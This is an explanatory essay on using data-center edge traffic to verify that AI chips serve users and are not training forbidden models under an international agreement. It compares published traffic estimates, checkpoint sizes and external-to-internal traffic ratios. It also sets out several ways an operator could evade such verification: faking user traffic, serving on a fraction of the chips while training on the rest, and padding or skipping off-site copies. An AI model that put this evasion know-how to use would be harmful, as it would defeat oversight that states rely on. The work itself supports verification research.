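# External user traffic as evidence that a data center is serving AI models

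## What crosses the edge of a data center, and why a verifier would measure it

External user traffic is the data that passes between a data center and the people or programs using the AI models it runs. It includes the questions and documents users send and the answers they receive. A data center needs this traffic to serve a model to the public, but it might train a new model for weeks without it. Some researchers who study how governments could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement have therefore looked at the cables that leave the building, since an inspector might learn what the chips inside are doing from those cables alone.

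### Training, inference and serving

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a program uses to predict how a piece of text continues. Training sets the weights. The program runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the real text, and calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error. It uses these corrections, called gradients, to adjust the weights slightly, then repeats the process with the next batch. For the largest models, developers spread the work over tens of thousands of specialized chips, which must repeatedly pool their gradients. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would occupy around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days.

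Inference means running a trained model, with its weights fixed, to turn an input into an output for any purpose. Serving is inference that answers requests from users outside the operator's organization. The operator is the party that runs the data center and makes claims about its use. A company that runs its model to write practice problems for its next model is doing inference but not serving.

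An agreement between states might forbid training above a certain size without restricting serving. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how to verify such a rule, though they do not present a size limit as ideal. A better rule would ban dangerous development directly, but they think the dangers are too poorly understood for that, and the amount of computing in a model's main training run is at least a rough proxy for the risk. They also think that states with little trust in each other might accept a size limit more readily than a duty to make a detailed safety case for every frontier model.

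Cutting a data center's power is the surest way to prove that it is not training anything. Scher and Thiergart list this as an emergency measure but reject it for normal use, because the same chips may be producing a great deal of economic value or supporting critical services. The chips therefore stay on, and the verifier (the party that checks the operator's claims) has to distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones. This is hard to do at the level of a single chip, since training and inference use the same basic arithmetic. The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful over time. Scher and Thiergart warn that inference on existing models can be dangerous too, and that better algorithms will reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run.

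### The networks of an AI data center

The chips sit in servers, the servers in racks, and the racks in pods, which are groups of chips joined into one unit by fast links. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, 2026) describes the networks that connect this hardware. The compute fabric, which runs at the highest speeds in the building, links chips to each other and carries the intermediate results of the calculation and, during training, the gradients. The storage fabric links the chips to the file systems and carries training data and saved copies of the weights. An ordinary Ethernet network, called the in-band network, carries the instructions that start and schedule jobs, as well as users' prompts and the answers to them. There is usually also an out-of-band management network, which technicians use to monitor and restart machines. A small number of optical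 fibers connect the building to the rest of the world.

Data centers have no standard network layout. Some operators give each network its own switches, while others let storage and in-band traffic share them. This complicates a verifier's work inside the building, where one cable may carry several kinds of traffic at once.

A single chat request passes through most of these networks. When someone types a question into a chat application, their phone or laptop encrypts it and sends it over the Internet. According to nacicankaya, the provider typically decrypts the question at an outpost near the user, and the traffic that reaches the data center is often plain text. The request enters through one of the fibers, and the in-band network carries it to a group of chips that have already loaded the model's weights from storage into memory.

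The chips then work in two phases. In the prefill phase, they process the whole question at once as a series of tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes, about four bytes each in English) and store intermediate results in a key-value cache. In the decoding phase, they use this cache to produce the answer one token at a time. Large services often run the two phases on different machines. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, spread each prefill unit for its V3 and R1 models over 4 servers and each decoding unit over 18. The cache therefore has to move from the prefill machines to the decoding machines, and within each set the chips exchange intermediate results throughout the calculation.

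Only the answer leaves the building. In the streaming format that OpenAI uses, each token goes out in a separate package with an identifier, a time stamp and the name of the model. The package travels back over the in-band network and out through the fiber to the user's screen. The token may be a single word, and the data added to it is many times larger, which matters for any attempt to count bytes.

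A training run, by contrast, can continue without a connection to the outside. The operator copies the dataset and code into the building's storage before the run begins, perhaps long before. The chips then read batches of data over the storage fabric, pool their gradients over the compute fabric, and occasionally write a copy of the weights back to storage. Some data will still cross the data center's boundary during the run, because engineers log in from elsewhere and monitoring tools send out their readings.

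### North-south, east-west and the facility edge

Network engineers call data that enters or leaves a data center north-south traffic, or external traffic. They call data that moves between machines inside the data center, including between chips and storage, east-west traffic, or internal traffic. In the chat request example, the question and the answer are north-south traffic, while the key-value cache and everything the chips exchange during the calculation are east-west traffic.

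The facility edge is the set of links that carry all declared external traffic into and out of the building. A meter on the known fibers misses traffic on an unknown one, so nacicankaya claims full coverage for monitoring at the edge only if the facility has no other connection to the world. Where that condition holds, the edge is a convenient place to measure because the verifier only needs equipment on a few fibers at the wall, even though the route between the data center and its users may include relays and outposts on several continents.

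North-south traffic need not involve users. Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues (2025), in *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic*, an Internet Engineering Task Force draft that has since expired, expect that operators will have to cooperate across data centers both to train language models and to serve them. When two buildings share one training run, the gradients they exchange cross the edges of both facilities and count as external traffic under the definitions above. A verifier therefore cannot infer serving from heavy external traffic alone.

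### The argument

Suppose an operator declares a data center full of AI chips and says the chips are answering customer requests. The case for checking this claim at the edge of the facility rests on five premises.

1. Serving needs exchange with the outside. The users are elsewhere, so their requests must come in and the answers must go out.
2. Training needs only staged data. Once the dataset and the code are in local storage, a run can continue without further input from outside.
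3. The volumes differ widely. A data center busy with serving exchanges so much more with the outside than one busy with training that ordinary variation does not blur the difference.
4. A verifier can measure the volumes, on all the links that matter and without having to trust the operator's own figures.
5. An operator cannot cheaply fake them. Producing traffic that looks like that of real users, while the chips do something else, costs more than the deception is worth.

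If all five hold, the expected amount of user traffic is evidence that the chips are serving AI models, and little or no traffic across the data center's edge is evidence that they are not.

The two inferences need different support. To infer from little traffic at the edge that the data center is serving nobody, a verifier needs to establish only that serving requires exchanging data with the outside and that every link has been measured. This conclusion is also limited, since the chips may be training a model, sitting idle or simulating the weather. An operator under suspicion will want the verifier to infer from heavy traffic that the data center is serving users, and that inference depends on everything else in the list, especially on the traffic being hard to fake.

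The presence of real user traffic also doesn't show that every chip is serving users. An operator with 100,000 chips could serve real customers on 10,000 of them and train a forbidden model on the rest, and all the traffic at the edge would be genuine. So there has to be enough traffic to account for all the chips said to be serving users, and the premise about volumes has to hold per chip as well as per building. The following sections test the premises in turn.

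### Where the idea stands in the literature

This argument is part of a wider task called workload classification, which means deciding from outside signs what kind of job a set of chips is running. Heim and colleagues list it as one of four things a cloud provider could verify about its customers. (The others are who the customer is, how much computing a job consumed, and finer details such as which dataset it used.) They cite research going back to 2017 that sorted jobs on supercomputers by type. Their new use for it is to identify which stage of an AI model's life a job belongs to, from early design through training and later refinement to deployment.

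In their procedure, the provider first lists the hardware configurations on which someone could train a frontier model, then collects measurements from known jobs on those machines and uses them to derive thresholds or train a classifier. Customers declare what they are doing, and the provider compares the declaration with the measurements, looking more closely where the result is uncertain. Some evidence suggests that such classifiers can work. One trained on readings from individual servers reached 95 percent accuracy, but its task was to tell apart ten model architectures, not to determine whether a chip was training or serving a model. Heim and colleagues add that researchers in this field mostly ran the labeled jobs themselves, on a narrow range of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator.

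They say little about external traffic. Their list of possible signs of a frontier training run ends with limited communication with outside networks, mentioned in a single clause after the number of chips, their steady utilization and the patterns of communication between them. They note elsewhere that cloud providers already meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes bill for it, and that these records could help show whether machines outside the cluster took part in a job. Yet their appendix on how easy ten observable attributes are to collect and to circumvent has no entry for external traffic.

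Heim and colleagues note that a customer who wants to hide a training run might, among other methods, alter the traffic to and from outside networks. They expect more thorough disguises to reduce efficiency more, and suggest that the loss might be prohibitive for a run that costs tens of millions of dollars. This is plausible for disguises that slow the chips down, such as a deliberately inefficient algorithm. It is much less clear for external traffic, because a separate machine could send extra bytes out of the building while the chips ran at full speed.

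Measurement is also easier in their setting, because the cloud provider owns the meters and the customer is the one under suspicion. Scher and Thiergart assume a harder case, in which one state checks another and the state under suspicion controls the building. They list nine possible differences between training and inference that a verifier might detect without reading any code, including power draw, chip utilization and numerical precision, but not user traffic at the facility edge. They consider several of the nine easy to spoof. For example, an operator could make training about 20 percent less efficient so that its utilization resembles that of inference, and a government could tolerate the loss.

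Bandwidth does appear on their list, but as something to restrict. They would cap what each pod can exchange with the rest of the world at a level that blocks gradients but lets tokens through. The reasoning is close to the argument above, except that training is the heavier workload at the boundary of a pod, because pods that share a run have to exchange gradients, while a pod that answers questions exchanges only text. At the edge of a building that contains the whole run, training is the lighter workload, because the gradients stay inside. The same meter reading can therefore support opposite conclusions depending on where the meter is placed. If a run spans several buildings, the heavy gradient traffic crosses the facility edge too.

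*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programs. One is a network layer, which mainly covers east-west traffic, the data that passes between racks, servers or even single chips. Devices vetted by both sides would record a random sample of this traffic, and analysts would compare it with the jobs the operator has declared. Like measuring traffic at the edge, this is meant to check whether a known data center is doing anything undeclared. It would provide much richer evidence but require equipment deep inside the building. Baker and colleagues also point out that looking only at an operator's public AI products would miss a model used in secret. Edge traffic at least covers private deployments whose users are outside the building.

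The most detailed treatment of the facility edge is by nacicankaya, who recommends installing monitoring equipment there first, at an estimated cost below 0.01 percent of the data center's. In principle, nacicankaya argues, a perfect record of north-south traffic would make monitoring elsewhere unnecessary, because every instruction, input and output that passes between the operator and the chips has to cross the edge. This argument depends on recording the contents of the traffic, which a verifier would later check against the operator's declarations. Measuring only the volume of traffic would require far less access but also provide much less information.

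## How many bytes serving and training exchange with the outside

A meter at the facility edge counts bytes, whereas an operator makes claims about chips. To compare the two, a verifier needs to know how much data a chip exchanges with the outside each second when it is serving users, and how much when it is training. For serving, the outgoing part is a product of two numbers:

outgoing bytes per second = tokens delivered per second × bytes per token

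The bytes per token cover all the data the data center sends to deliver one token, including formatting and protocol data. Incoming prompts add their own traffic, which is also tokens per second multiplied by bytes per token. The tokens per second depend on the chips, the model and user demand, but the provider can change the bytes per token in software by packaging its answers differently.

The way a server packages tokens can change how much data it sends out by a factor of about 60. According to figures from DeepSeek that nacicankaya quotes, a server with eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) produced about 14,800 output tokens per second on average while decoding. At four bytes of plain English per token, the server sends out 59 kilobytes (kB) per second. If each token travels in its own 250-byte package, it sends out 3.7 megabytes (MB) per second for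 the same work.

### Four estimates of serving traffic

Four recent estimates of this traffic were all made for proposals to monitor or limit it. nacicankaya starts from a pod of 256 Nvidia Hopper GPUs in 32 servers and assumes that it performs as well as DeepSeek's machines. Six of the servers handle prefill and 26 handle decoding, so the pod delivers about 385,000 tokens per second. In OpenAI's streaming format, a package containing the word "Hello" has 228 characters, which nacicankaya rounds up to 250 bytes. At that size per token, the pod sends out 96 MB per second, or 0.77 gigabits per second (Gb/s). A data center with 200,000 GPUs would contain just under 800 such pods and send out about 600 Gb/s. Each pod receives only 1.8 MB per second, because a prompt arrives in one piece with little packaging. nacicankaya describes the estimate as "minimum traffic for maximum inference use", meaning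 that the chips are fully busy serving users and no other traffic crosses the data center's edge.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) make a similar calculation for 100,000 Hopper GPUs in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They assume 2,000 output tokens per second per GPU and 200 bytes per token, which gives 40 gigabytes per second, or 320 Gb/s. They were estimating the storage needed for a year of records, so they chose assumptions that make the figure large and call the result a pessimistic upper bound. Because their lead author also wrote the nacicankaya estimate, and both calculations rest on DeepSeek's throughput and OpenAI's format, the agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

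*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a project supervised by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, gives a much lower estimate: a group of 72 GPUs needs to exchange only 1.4 MB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume two bytes per token and 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, the upper end of what they consider realistic for the model DeepSeek-R1 on existing hardware. The estimate covers only the data needed for serving, after sensible compression, and a commercial service may send far more. They call it imprecise and meant only to show that serving needs orders of magnitude less communication between groups of chips than training does.

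The fourth estimate is in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* by Lucid Computing, a company developing a system to limit the traffic of pods. Lucid models a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs serving a model with 6 trillion parameters (weights). The model uses 400 billion of them for each token, at two operations each. At half its peak speed, the rack could therefore read at most 450,000 prompt tokens per second. Its memory speed limits it to writing about 100,000 tokens per second. Lucid counts four bytes per token, then multiplies by up to three to allow for encryption, web protocols, formatting and repeated transmissions. The result is 5 to 6 MB per second coming in and 1 to 2 MB per second going out. Lucid states that an AI research tool generated the analysis, and the company has not yet built or attacked the system it describes.

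Dividing each estimate by its number of GPUs makes them comparable.

| Estimate | Output tokens per second per GPU | Bytes per output token | Outgoing traffic per GPU | Incoming traffic per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nacicankaya | 1,500 | 250 | 376 kB/s | 7 kB/s |
| Cankaya and colleagues | 2,000 | 200 | 400 kB/s | Negligible by comparison |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 10,000 (all tokens) | 2 | 20 kB/s (both directions) | Included in the previous figure |
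| Lucid Computing | 1,400 | 10 to 20 | 14 to 28 kB/s | 69 to 83 kB/s |

### The effect of the streaming format

The highest and lowest figures for outgoing traffic differ by a factor of almost 30, mostly because the estimates assume different amounts of packaging around each token. nacicankaya and Lucid assume nearly the same number of output tokens per GPU, yet nacicankaya's GPU sends out 13 to 27 times as much data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume the fastest chips but still arrive at a low figure. If their GPU sent each token in a 250-byte package, it would send out 2.5 MB per second, far more than in any of the other estimates.

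Most of a streamed package is repetition. OpenAI's *Chat Completions streaming events*, the format's reference page, specifies that the identifier and time stamp stay the same in every package of an answer. A real stream from November 2025, saved by a programmer as the test file *complex object streaming*, opens with a package of about 320 characters that contains none of the answer's text. One of its fields contains random letters. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* explains that the company adds such padding by default to even out package sizes, which could otherwise help an eavesdropper. Customers who trust their network can turn it off to save bandwidth. An estimate of 200 to 250 bytes per token therefore looks somewhat low for this format, especially as the network adds its own headers to each package.

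Providers can instead put several tokens in each package, and Cankaya and colleagues recommend at least ten to protect privacy. In their scheme, the verifier keeps a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the traffic. If a package held only one token, the verifier could identify it by hashing all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and finding the match. Putting ten tokens in a 200-byte package would also cut the monitored traffic by a factor of eight, to about 24 bytes per token.

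A 500-token answer sent in a single package needs about 4.4 bytes per token. To reach the two bytes per token that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume, the provider would also have to compress the text. Replacing each token with a number isn't quite enough, because two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens.

Packaging may happen outside the data center, for example at the outposts that decrypt users' messages. Each user would still receive 250 bytes per token, but the links at the facility edge would carry only a few bytes per token.

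### How many tokens a chip delivers

Throughput varies less than packaging, but still by several times. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces DeepSeek's account of 24 hours in February 2025, which has the best public figures on a real service. An average of about 227 eight-GPU servers processed a total of 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens that day, or about 1,070 output tokens per second per GPU, including the GPUs used for prefill.

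*Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (SGLang Team, 2025) reports higher throughput on similar hardware. In a test on 96 H100s, each eight-GPU server produced 22,300 output tokens per second, or about 2,800 per GPU. The test was a benchmark with fixed-length prompts, which is easier than serving the public.

Traffic per chip also depends on the speed an operator chooses to offer. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explain that every serving system trades total output against the speed at which each user receives tokens. A provider that promises fast answers gets fewer tokens from each chip than one that lets its customers wait, so a verifier who sees low traffic per chip may be looking at a premium service.

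Demand changes during the day as well. DeepSeek's service occupied 278 servers at its peak, and at night the company moved some of them to research and training. The four estimates in the table are for fully busy chips, so a real service will usually exchange fewer bytes than estimated for a given format.

### Whether more data flows in or out

The estimates also differ on whether more data goes out or comes in. The pod in nacicankaya's estimate sends out 53 times as much data as it receives, while the rack in Lucid's estimate receives roughly three to five times as much as it sends out.

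DeepSeek's figures show that both can be right, depending on how many bytes the service sends per output token. The service read 3.6 tokens for every token it wrote, so at four bytes per token in both directions, users sent 2.4 terabytes (TB) during the day and received 0.7 TB. If the service instead packaged each output token individually, at 250 bytes per token, it sent 42 TB, or 17 times as much as it received. The two directions balance at a little over 14 bytes per output token. The format also changes total traffic, from 20 kB per second per GPU in plain text to about 280 kB per second per GPU with individually packaged tokens.

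The plain-text figure happens to match Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate of 20 kB per second, although they assume far more tokens per GPU and half as many bytes per token. This makes 20 kB per second a reasonable low case for a busy text service.

Some of the input text may never cross the data center's edge. DeepSeek found 56 percent of its input tokens in a cache on disk because it had already processed the same opening passages. In a long conversation, each new request usually includes everything said so far. The chat application has to send all of that text into the building at every turn if it stores the conversation outside, but only the user's latest message has to come in if the conversation is stored inside. Lucid assumes the conversation is stored outside, because its system sends successive requests to randomly chosen pods.

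Cankaya and colleagues expect outgoing traffic to be at least of the same order as incoming traffic, even if prompts contain 20 times as many tokens as answers. They divide the 200 bytes of packaging per output token by 20 and conclude that outgoing traffic is about ten times larger. But this counts only one byte per prompt token. With four bytes, the ratio falls to 2.5, and incoming traffic would be larger if users sent more than 50 tokens for every token they received. Their assumption thus holds for ordinary chat in a streaming format, but by a smaller margin than they calculate.

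### Measurements at the users' end

Researchers have measured AI traffic mainly on users' devices and mobile networks rather than at data centers. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (2025) reports that, in a test of several popular open models, a prompt and its answer together averaged 7,593 bytes, comparable to email or web browsing. At 250 bytes per token, that would be only about 30 tokens, so either the answers were very short or the test used a more compact format.

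Agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, exchange much more. According to *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026), which analyzes measurements collected for a mobile network standards body, a personal assistant agent sent about 176 kB to the wider network and received 354 kB per turn. The channel used to control the agent carried only 4 kB in one direction and 50 kB in the other. An agent may also fetch web pages over the same connection, so some of this traffic may not have gone to or from the data center running the model.

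The telecom company Ericsson examined generative AI traffic on mobile networks as a whole in a report that RCR Wireless (2025) dates to June 2025. According to TelecomLead's summary, *Ericsson Mobility Report*, users sent 26 percent of the data and received 74 percent, compared with about 10 and 90 percent for mobile traffic in general. *MINT* (2026), a study of recorded network traffic from AI applications, quotes the same split but warns against relying on a single average. Its second-by-second analysis found that each application moves through two or three distinct stages, some dominated by uploads and others by downloads.

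These results are consistent with a service that sends out more than it takes in, but they don't show what crosses the facility edge. Servers between the user and the data center may wrap messages in extra data, store parts of a conversation or answer some requests directly. nacicankaya had no real data on what makes up the traffic at the edge of an AI cluster. To show that monitoring would remain affordable, nacicankaya assumed 100 times the traffic estimated for text serving. This was a safety margin rather than a forecast, but it gives an idea of the uncertainty.

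### Images, video and long prompts

For services that handle more than text, the traffic per chip depends on how much computing each byte takes. In an experiment by nacicankaya, a fast image generator on H100 GPUs produced about 300 times as much output data per GPU-hour as language models. nacicankaya considers this comparable to the overhead of streaming text one token at a time, particularly if the images are compressed before they are sent.

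Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured text, image and video generation on a cluster of two servers with two A100 GPUs each. With one request every two seconds, images of 1024 by 1024 pixels caused traffic peaks of about 700 kB per second, while text answers of around 500 words produced much less. Five-second video clips also produced less traffic than images, because each clip took so much computing that the chips worked for long periods between short bursts of data. These measurements are of traffic between the two servers, so they are only a rough guide to what would leave a building. But they suggest that a data center generating video could be fully occupied with users and still send out little data per chip.

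Pictures that users send in increase incoming traffic. Lucid Computing estimates that image-heavy prompts bring in 50 to 150 bytes for each token the model processes, compared with about four for text. A rack devoted to processing such prompts would receive 30 to 60 MB per second, or 420 to 830 kB per second per GPU. That exceeds even the outgoing traffic in nacicankaya's estimate. Lucid expects the same rack to send out around 10 MB per second if it turns documents into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the documents' meaning for use in search.

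Long text prompts contain little data relative to the computation they require. A million-token prompt is about 4 MB of text, and Lucid's whole rack would need more than two seconds to process it. At the prefill speed DeepSeek reported, 73,700 tokens per second for an eight-GPU server, each GPU takes in 37 kB per second. A GPU that generates answers in OpenAI's format sends out more than ten times as much. So if customers mainly upload contracts or code and ask for short summaries, the chips may be just as busy as those of a chat service while exchanging a fraction of the data.

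### Reasoning tokens that users never receive

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Some providers send this text to the user. In an example from SGLang's *DeepSeek R1*, a guide to running that model, the user's program prints the reasoning under the heading "Thinking" and the answer below it. Other providers withhold the reasoning or send only a summary. The chips still have to compute the hidden tokens, but those tokens never leave the building.

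The formula at the start of this section therefore counts tokens delivered. To infer how many tokens the chips computed, a verifier has to divide by the share that users receive. Suppose, for illustration, that users receive one token in five. With 250-byte packages and DeepSeek's mix of input and output, total traffic falls from about 280 to 70 kB per second per GPU. If the tokens are sent as plain text, it falls only from 20 to 16 kB, because most of the bytes are prompts, which users have to send either way.

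The actual share varies by model and by question, and the verifier can't measure it directly. OpenAI's format can include a final chunk that lists the total number of tokens used in a request, with a breakdown of the tokens the model generated. But the operator produces this count, so a verifier would have to check it against another source before using it to explain why a data center with busy chips sends out so little data.

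### What a training run exchanges

The external traffic of a training run at a single site consists of training data, monitoring readings and any copies of the results that the operator sends elsewhere.

Lucid's reference run for a future frontier model uses 40 trillion tokens, or 160 TB of text at four bytes per token. Cankaya and colleagues describe 100 Gb/s as a typical speed for a link at the edge of a data center. One such link could deliver the whole dataset in less than four hours. The dataset would also fit on six 28 TB hard drives, for which they quote a price of about 500 euros each, and someone could carry the drives into the building in a bag.

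Reading the data from the building's own storage is faster still. DeepSeek built a file system called 3FS that loads datasets and saves checkpoints. According to DeepSeek's *open infra index*, a cluster of 180 storage machines running 3FS can deliver 6.6 tebibytes (about 7.3 TB) per second. At that speed, reading all 160 TB would take 22 seconds. Since the operator can bring the data in beforehand, a verifier who starts measuring on the first day of training may find almost no incoming traffic.

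Video datasets are larger. An assumed dataset of ten million hours of video, compressed to one megabit per second, would total 4.5 petabytes (4,500 TB), 28 times as much as the text. Bringing it in over a single 100 Gb/s link would take about four days. If the operator spread the transfer over 90 days, it would average 4.6 Gb/s. Higher-quality video would increase the total in proportion to its bitrate.

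Monitoring adds a small but continuous flow. If each GPU and the equipment around it together sent 1 kB of readings per second to an outside control room (again an assumption), 32,000 GPUs would produce 0.26 Gb/s. That is more traffic than the text dataset requires over the same period. An operator could reduce it by summarizing the readings inside the building first.

The most important item is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which training can resume. Large runs need checkpoints because machines fail often. Cankaya and colleagues cite figures from Meta, whose Llama 3 run on 16,384 H100s was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or almost eight times a day. A copy in the building's own storage is enough to recover from these failures and adds nothing to external traffic. A second copy at another site protects against fire, sabotage or the loss of the whole storage system.

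A checkpoint is much larger than the served model because, besides the weights, it contains running averages and other values needed to continue training. Lucid Computing assumes 8 bytes per parameter for training with low-precision numbers and mentions about 16 bytes as the conventional figure. Lucid also assumes that current frontier models have 6 trillion parameters. At 8 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of that size would take up 48 TB, while the weights alone would take up 6 TB in the format Lucid assumes for serving.

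### An example with 32,000 GPUs over 90 days

Lucid estimates that its reference run would occupy about 32,000 GPUs for three months. The table below shows the average external traffic of a data center that size over 90 days, depending on what the chips do and which copies the operator sends off-site.

| Activity | Assumption | Average traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, one token per package | 376 kB/s per GPU | 96 Gb/s |
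| Serving, compact format | 20 kB/s per GPU | 5.1 Gb/s |
| Training data brought in during the run | 40 trillion tokens at 4 bytes | 0.16 Gb/s |
| Monitoring | 1 kB/s per GPU | 0.26 Gb/s |
| Daily off-site copy, 6-trillion-parameter model | 48 TB | 4.4 Gb/s |
| Daily off-site copy, 60-trillion-parameter model | 480 TB | 44 Gb/s |

If the operator keeps all checkpoints in the building, training exchanges far less data with the outside than serving does. The training data alone amounts to less than a five-hundredth of the traffic from serving in OpenAI's format, and to about a thirtieth of the traffic from serving in a compact format. Counting monitoring traffic as well reduces the difference in the compact case to a factor of twelve, which would still be enough to distinguish a data center where every chip is serving from one where every chip is training.

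With a daily copy of the smaller checkpoint, however, the training run's traffic rises to 4.9 Gb/s, including data and monitoring, compared with 5.1 Gb/s for compact serving. The assumptions are too uncertain for a verifier to distinguish the two by volume. If serving packages each token individually, training would still produce only about a twentieth as much traffic.

The table is a guide to orders of magnitude only, because the example mixes model sizes and chip generations. Lucid's run of 40 trillion tokens is for a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size of current frontier models. Its checkpoint would be 480 TB, and copying that off-site every day would add 44 Gb/s, nearly nine times the traffic of the compact service. The smaller, frontier-size model needs about a tenth of the computing for each token, so the same chips could process 40 trillion tokens in nine days or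 400 trillion in 90 days. Processing 400 trillion would raise the incoming data to 1.6 Gb/s and put the run's traffic slightly above that of compact serving. The higher serving figure also comes from Hopper chips, while Lucid's run uses a newer generation.

It is unclear how often operators copy checkpoints off-site, and daily full copies are a high-end assumption. One full copy of the 48 TB checkpoint a week adds 0.6 Gb/s, and a weekly copy of the weights alone adds less than 0.1 Gb/s. Off-site copies are optional, so an operator can skip them to make a training run look quiet or send more to make it look like a busy service. Serving also involves some bulk transfers, because the weights have to reach the data center when a provider releases a new model. Delivering a 6 TB model over one day adds 0.56 Gb/s.

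A verifier who knows only how many bytes a data center exchanges cannot tell whether all of its chips serve users or only some, because the number of bytes also depends on the format. In the example, a service on all 32,000 GPUs exchanges 640 MB per second in a compact format. About 1,700 GPUs would produce the same traffic if they sent each token in its own package, leaving more than 30,000 free to train.

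## The ratio of external to internal traffic as a classifier

The volume of external traffic is ambiguous on its own, so a verifier might also measure traffic inside the data center and use the ratio of external to internal traffic to classify the workload as training or serving. A training run moves data mainly between chips and sends little outside, so a low ratio would suggest training and a higher ratio would suggest serving.

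The definition is simple:

external-to-internal ratio = north-south bytes ÷ east-west bytes

Both totals have to cover the same period. The verifier also has to specify which internal links count, because the result depends heavily on that choice.

### The choice of internal links

The pod of 256 Hopper GPUs described earlier sends out 0.77 Gb/s when all its chips serve users. nacicankaya puts the capacity of its links to other pods at 204.8 terabits per second (Tb/s), from eight switches with 64 ports of 400 Gb/s each. The ratio of external traffic to this capacity is about 4 in a million. So even when a pod only serves users, a verifier can't expect its external traffic to reach an intuitive threshold such as 1 percent of the total.

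The ratio for the same service is very different with other internal links. The table includes a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs, which exchange data over fast copper links called NVLink. Each GPU is assumed to send out as much data as one in the Hopper pod.

| Internal links counted | Internal traffic or capacity | External traffic | Ratio, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink within a 72-GPU rack, capacity | 1,040 Tb/s | 0.22 Gb/s | 0.2 |
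| Links between 256-GPU pods, capacity | 204.8 Tb/s | 0.77 Gb/s | 4 |
| Storage links of a 256-GPU pod, capacity | 25.6 Tb/s | 0.77 Gb/s | 30 |
| Storage links of a 256-GPU pod, average use | 1.5 Tb/s | 0.77 Gb/s | 500 |

The highest ratio is more than 2,000 times the lowest, although the external traffic per GPU is the same in every case. A threshold from one data center is therefore meaningless at another unless the verifier counts the same links at both.

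Dividing external traffic by the capacity of the internal links only rescales it, because that capacity stays the same when the chips switch from serving to training. The traffic those links actually carry does depend on the workload. If each pod serves users on its own, the links between pods may carry almost nothing, and the ratio of external to internal traffic becomes very large. A training run that spans several pods fills those links with gradients and lowers the ratio, so in this case the ratio would distinguish serving from training well. But some of Google's pods contain more than 9,000 chips, and nacicankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could fit inside one. The links between pods would then carry little traffic during training as well.

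Counting the bytes is also difficult in practice. An external request crosses several internal links on its way to the chips, so a counter on a switch that also carries storage traffic will include it in the internal total. Data that passes through three switches appears in three counters. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a computing cluster used by a single organization to develop language models, shows how much traffic counts can differ between ports. At the peak of one job, the switches in one pod recorded 45.2 GB per second on the ports facing the servers but only 22.9 GB per second on the ports facing the next level of switches. During another job, the ports facing the next level carried more traffic.

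### The averaging period

Both kinds of traffic come in bursts, so the ratio depends on how long the verifier measures. For DeepSeek's file system, nacicankaya quotes storage traffic of about 3 GB per second on average and 40 GB per second at the peak. Dividing external traffic by the average gives a ratio about thirteen times as high as dividing it by the peak. In the *SAKURAONE* cluster, traffic on the ports facing the servers ranged from 254.5 to 626.9 GB per second within a few seconds, partly because a second job was using the same pod. Readings at 60-second intervals smoothed out the shorter bursts within each training step.

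External traffic can be just as uneven. The daily off-site copy of a 48 TB checkpoint resembles a compact text service when averaged over the day, but over a single 100 Gb/s link it takes 64 minutes and leaves the link almost idle the rest of the time. A verifier who records only daily totals can't see this difference. But a reading of a few minutes may fall in a quiet period of a genuine service, so the verifier needs to measure at short intervals over at least a full day.

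### Why dividing by internal traffic can add noise

Division is useful when it cancels variation that has nothing to do with the type of work. As more people use a service, it moves more data both outside and inside the building, and the ratio may stay steady while the volume rises. Whether this benefit outweighs the extra noise depends on how closely the two kinds of traffic move together. With N for external traffic and E for internal traffic, the variance of the ratio's logarithm is

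Var(log N − log E) = Var(log N) + Var(log E) − 2 Cov(log N, log E)

The ratio is steadier than external traffic alone only if twice the covariance exceeds the variance of log E. When internal traffic fluctuates for reasons unrelated to external traffic, such as another job starting in the same pod, dividing by it makes the measurement worse. The verifier can't easily subtract the other job's traffic because, as *SAKURAONE* notes, pod-level counters combine the traffic of every job in the pod.

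Serving a large model also moves a lot of data internally. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized parts, often on different chips. Suppose a model has 60 layers and represents each token in each layer as 7,000 one-byte numbers. If each layer sends these numbers to eight other chips and gets equally long results back, the chips exchange 6.7 MB per token, 27,000 times as much as a 250-byte package sent to the user. Training the same model also sends corrections back through the layers, which roughly doubles the internal traffic, and adds the token's share of the gradient exchange. In this example, internal traffic per token differs much less between serving and training than external traffic does, so dividing by internal traffic does little to tell them apart.

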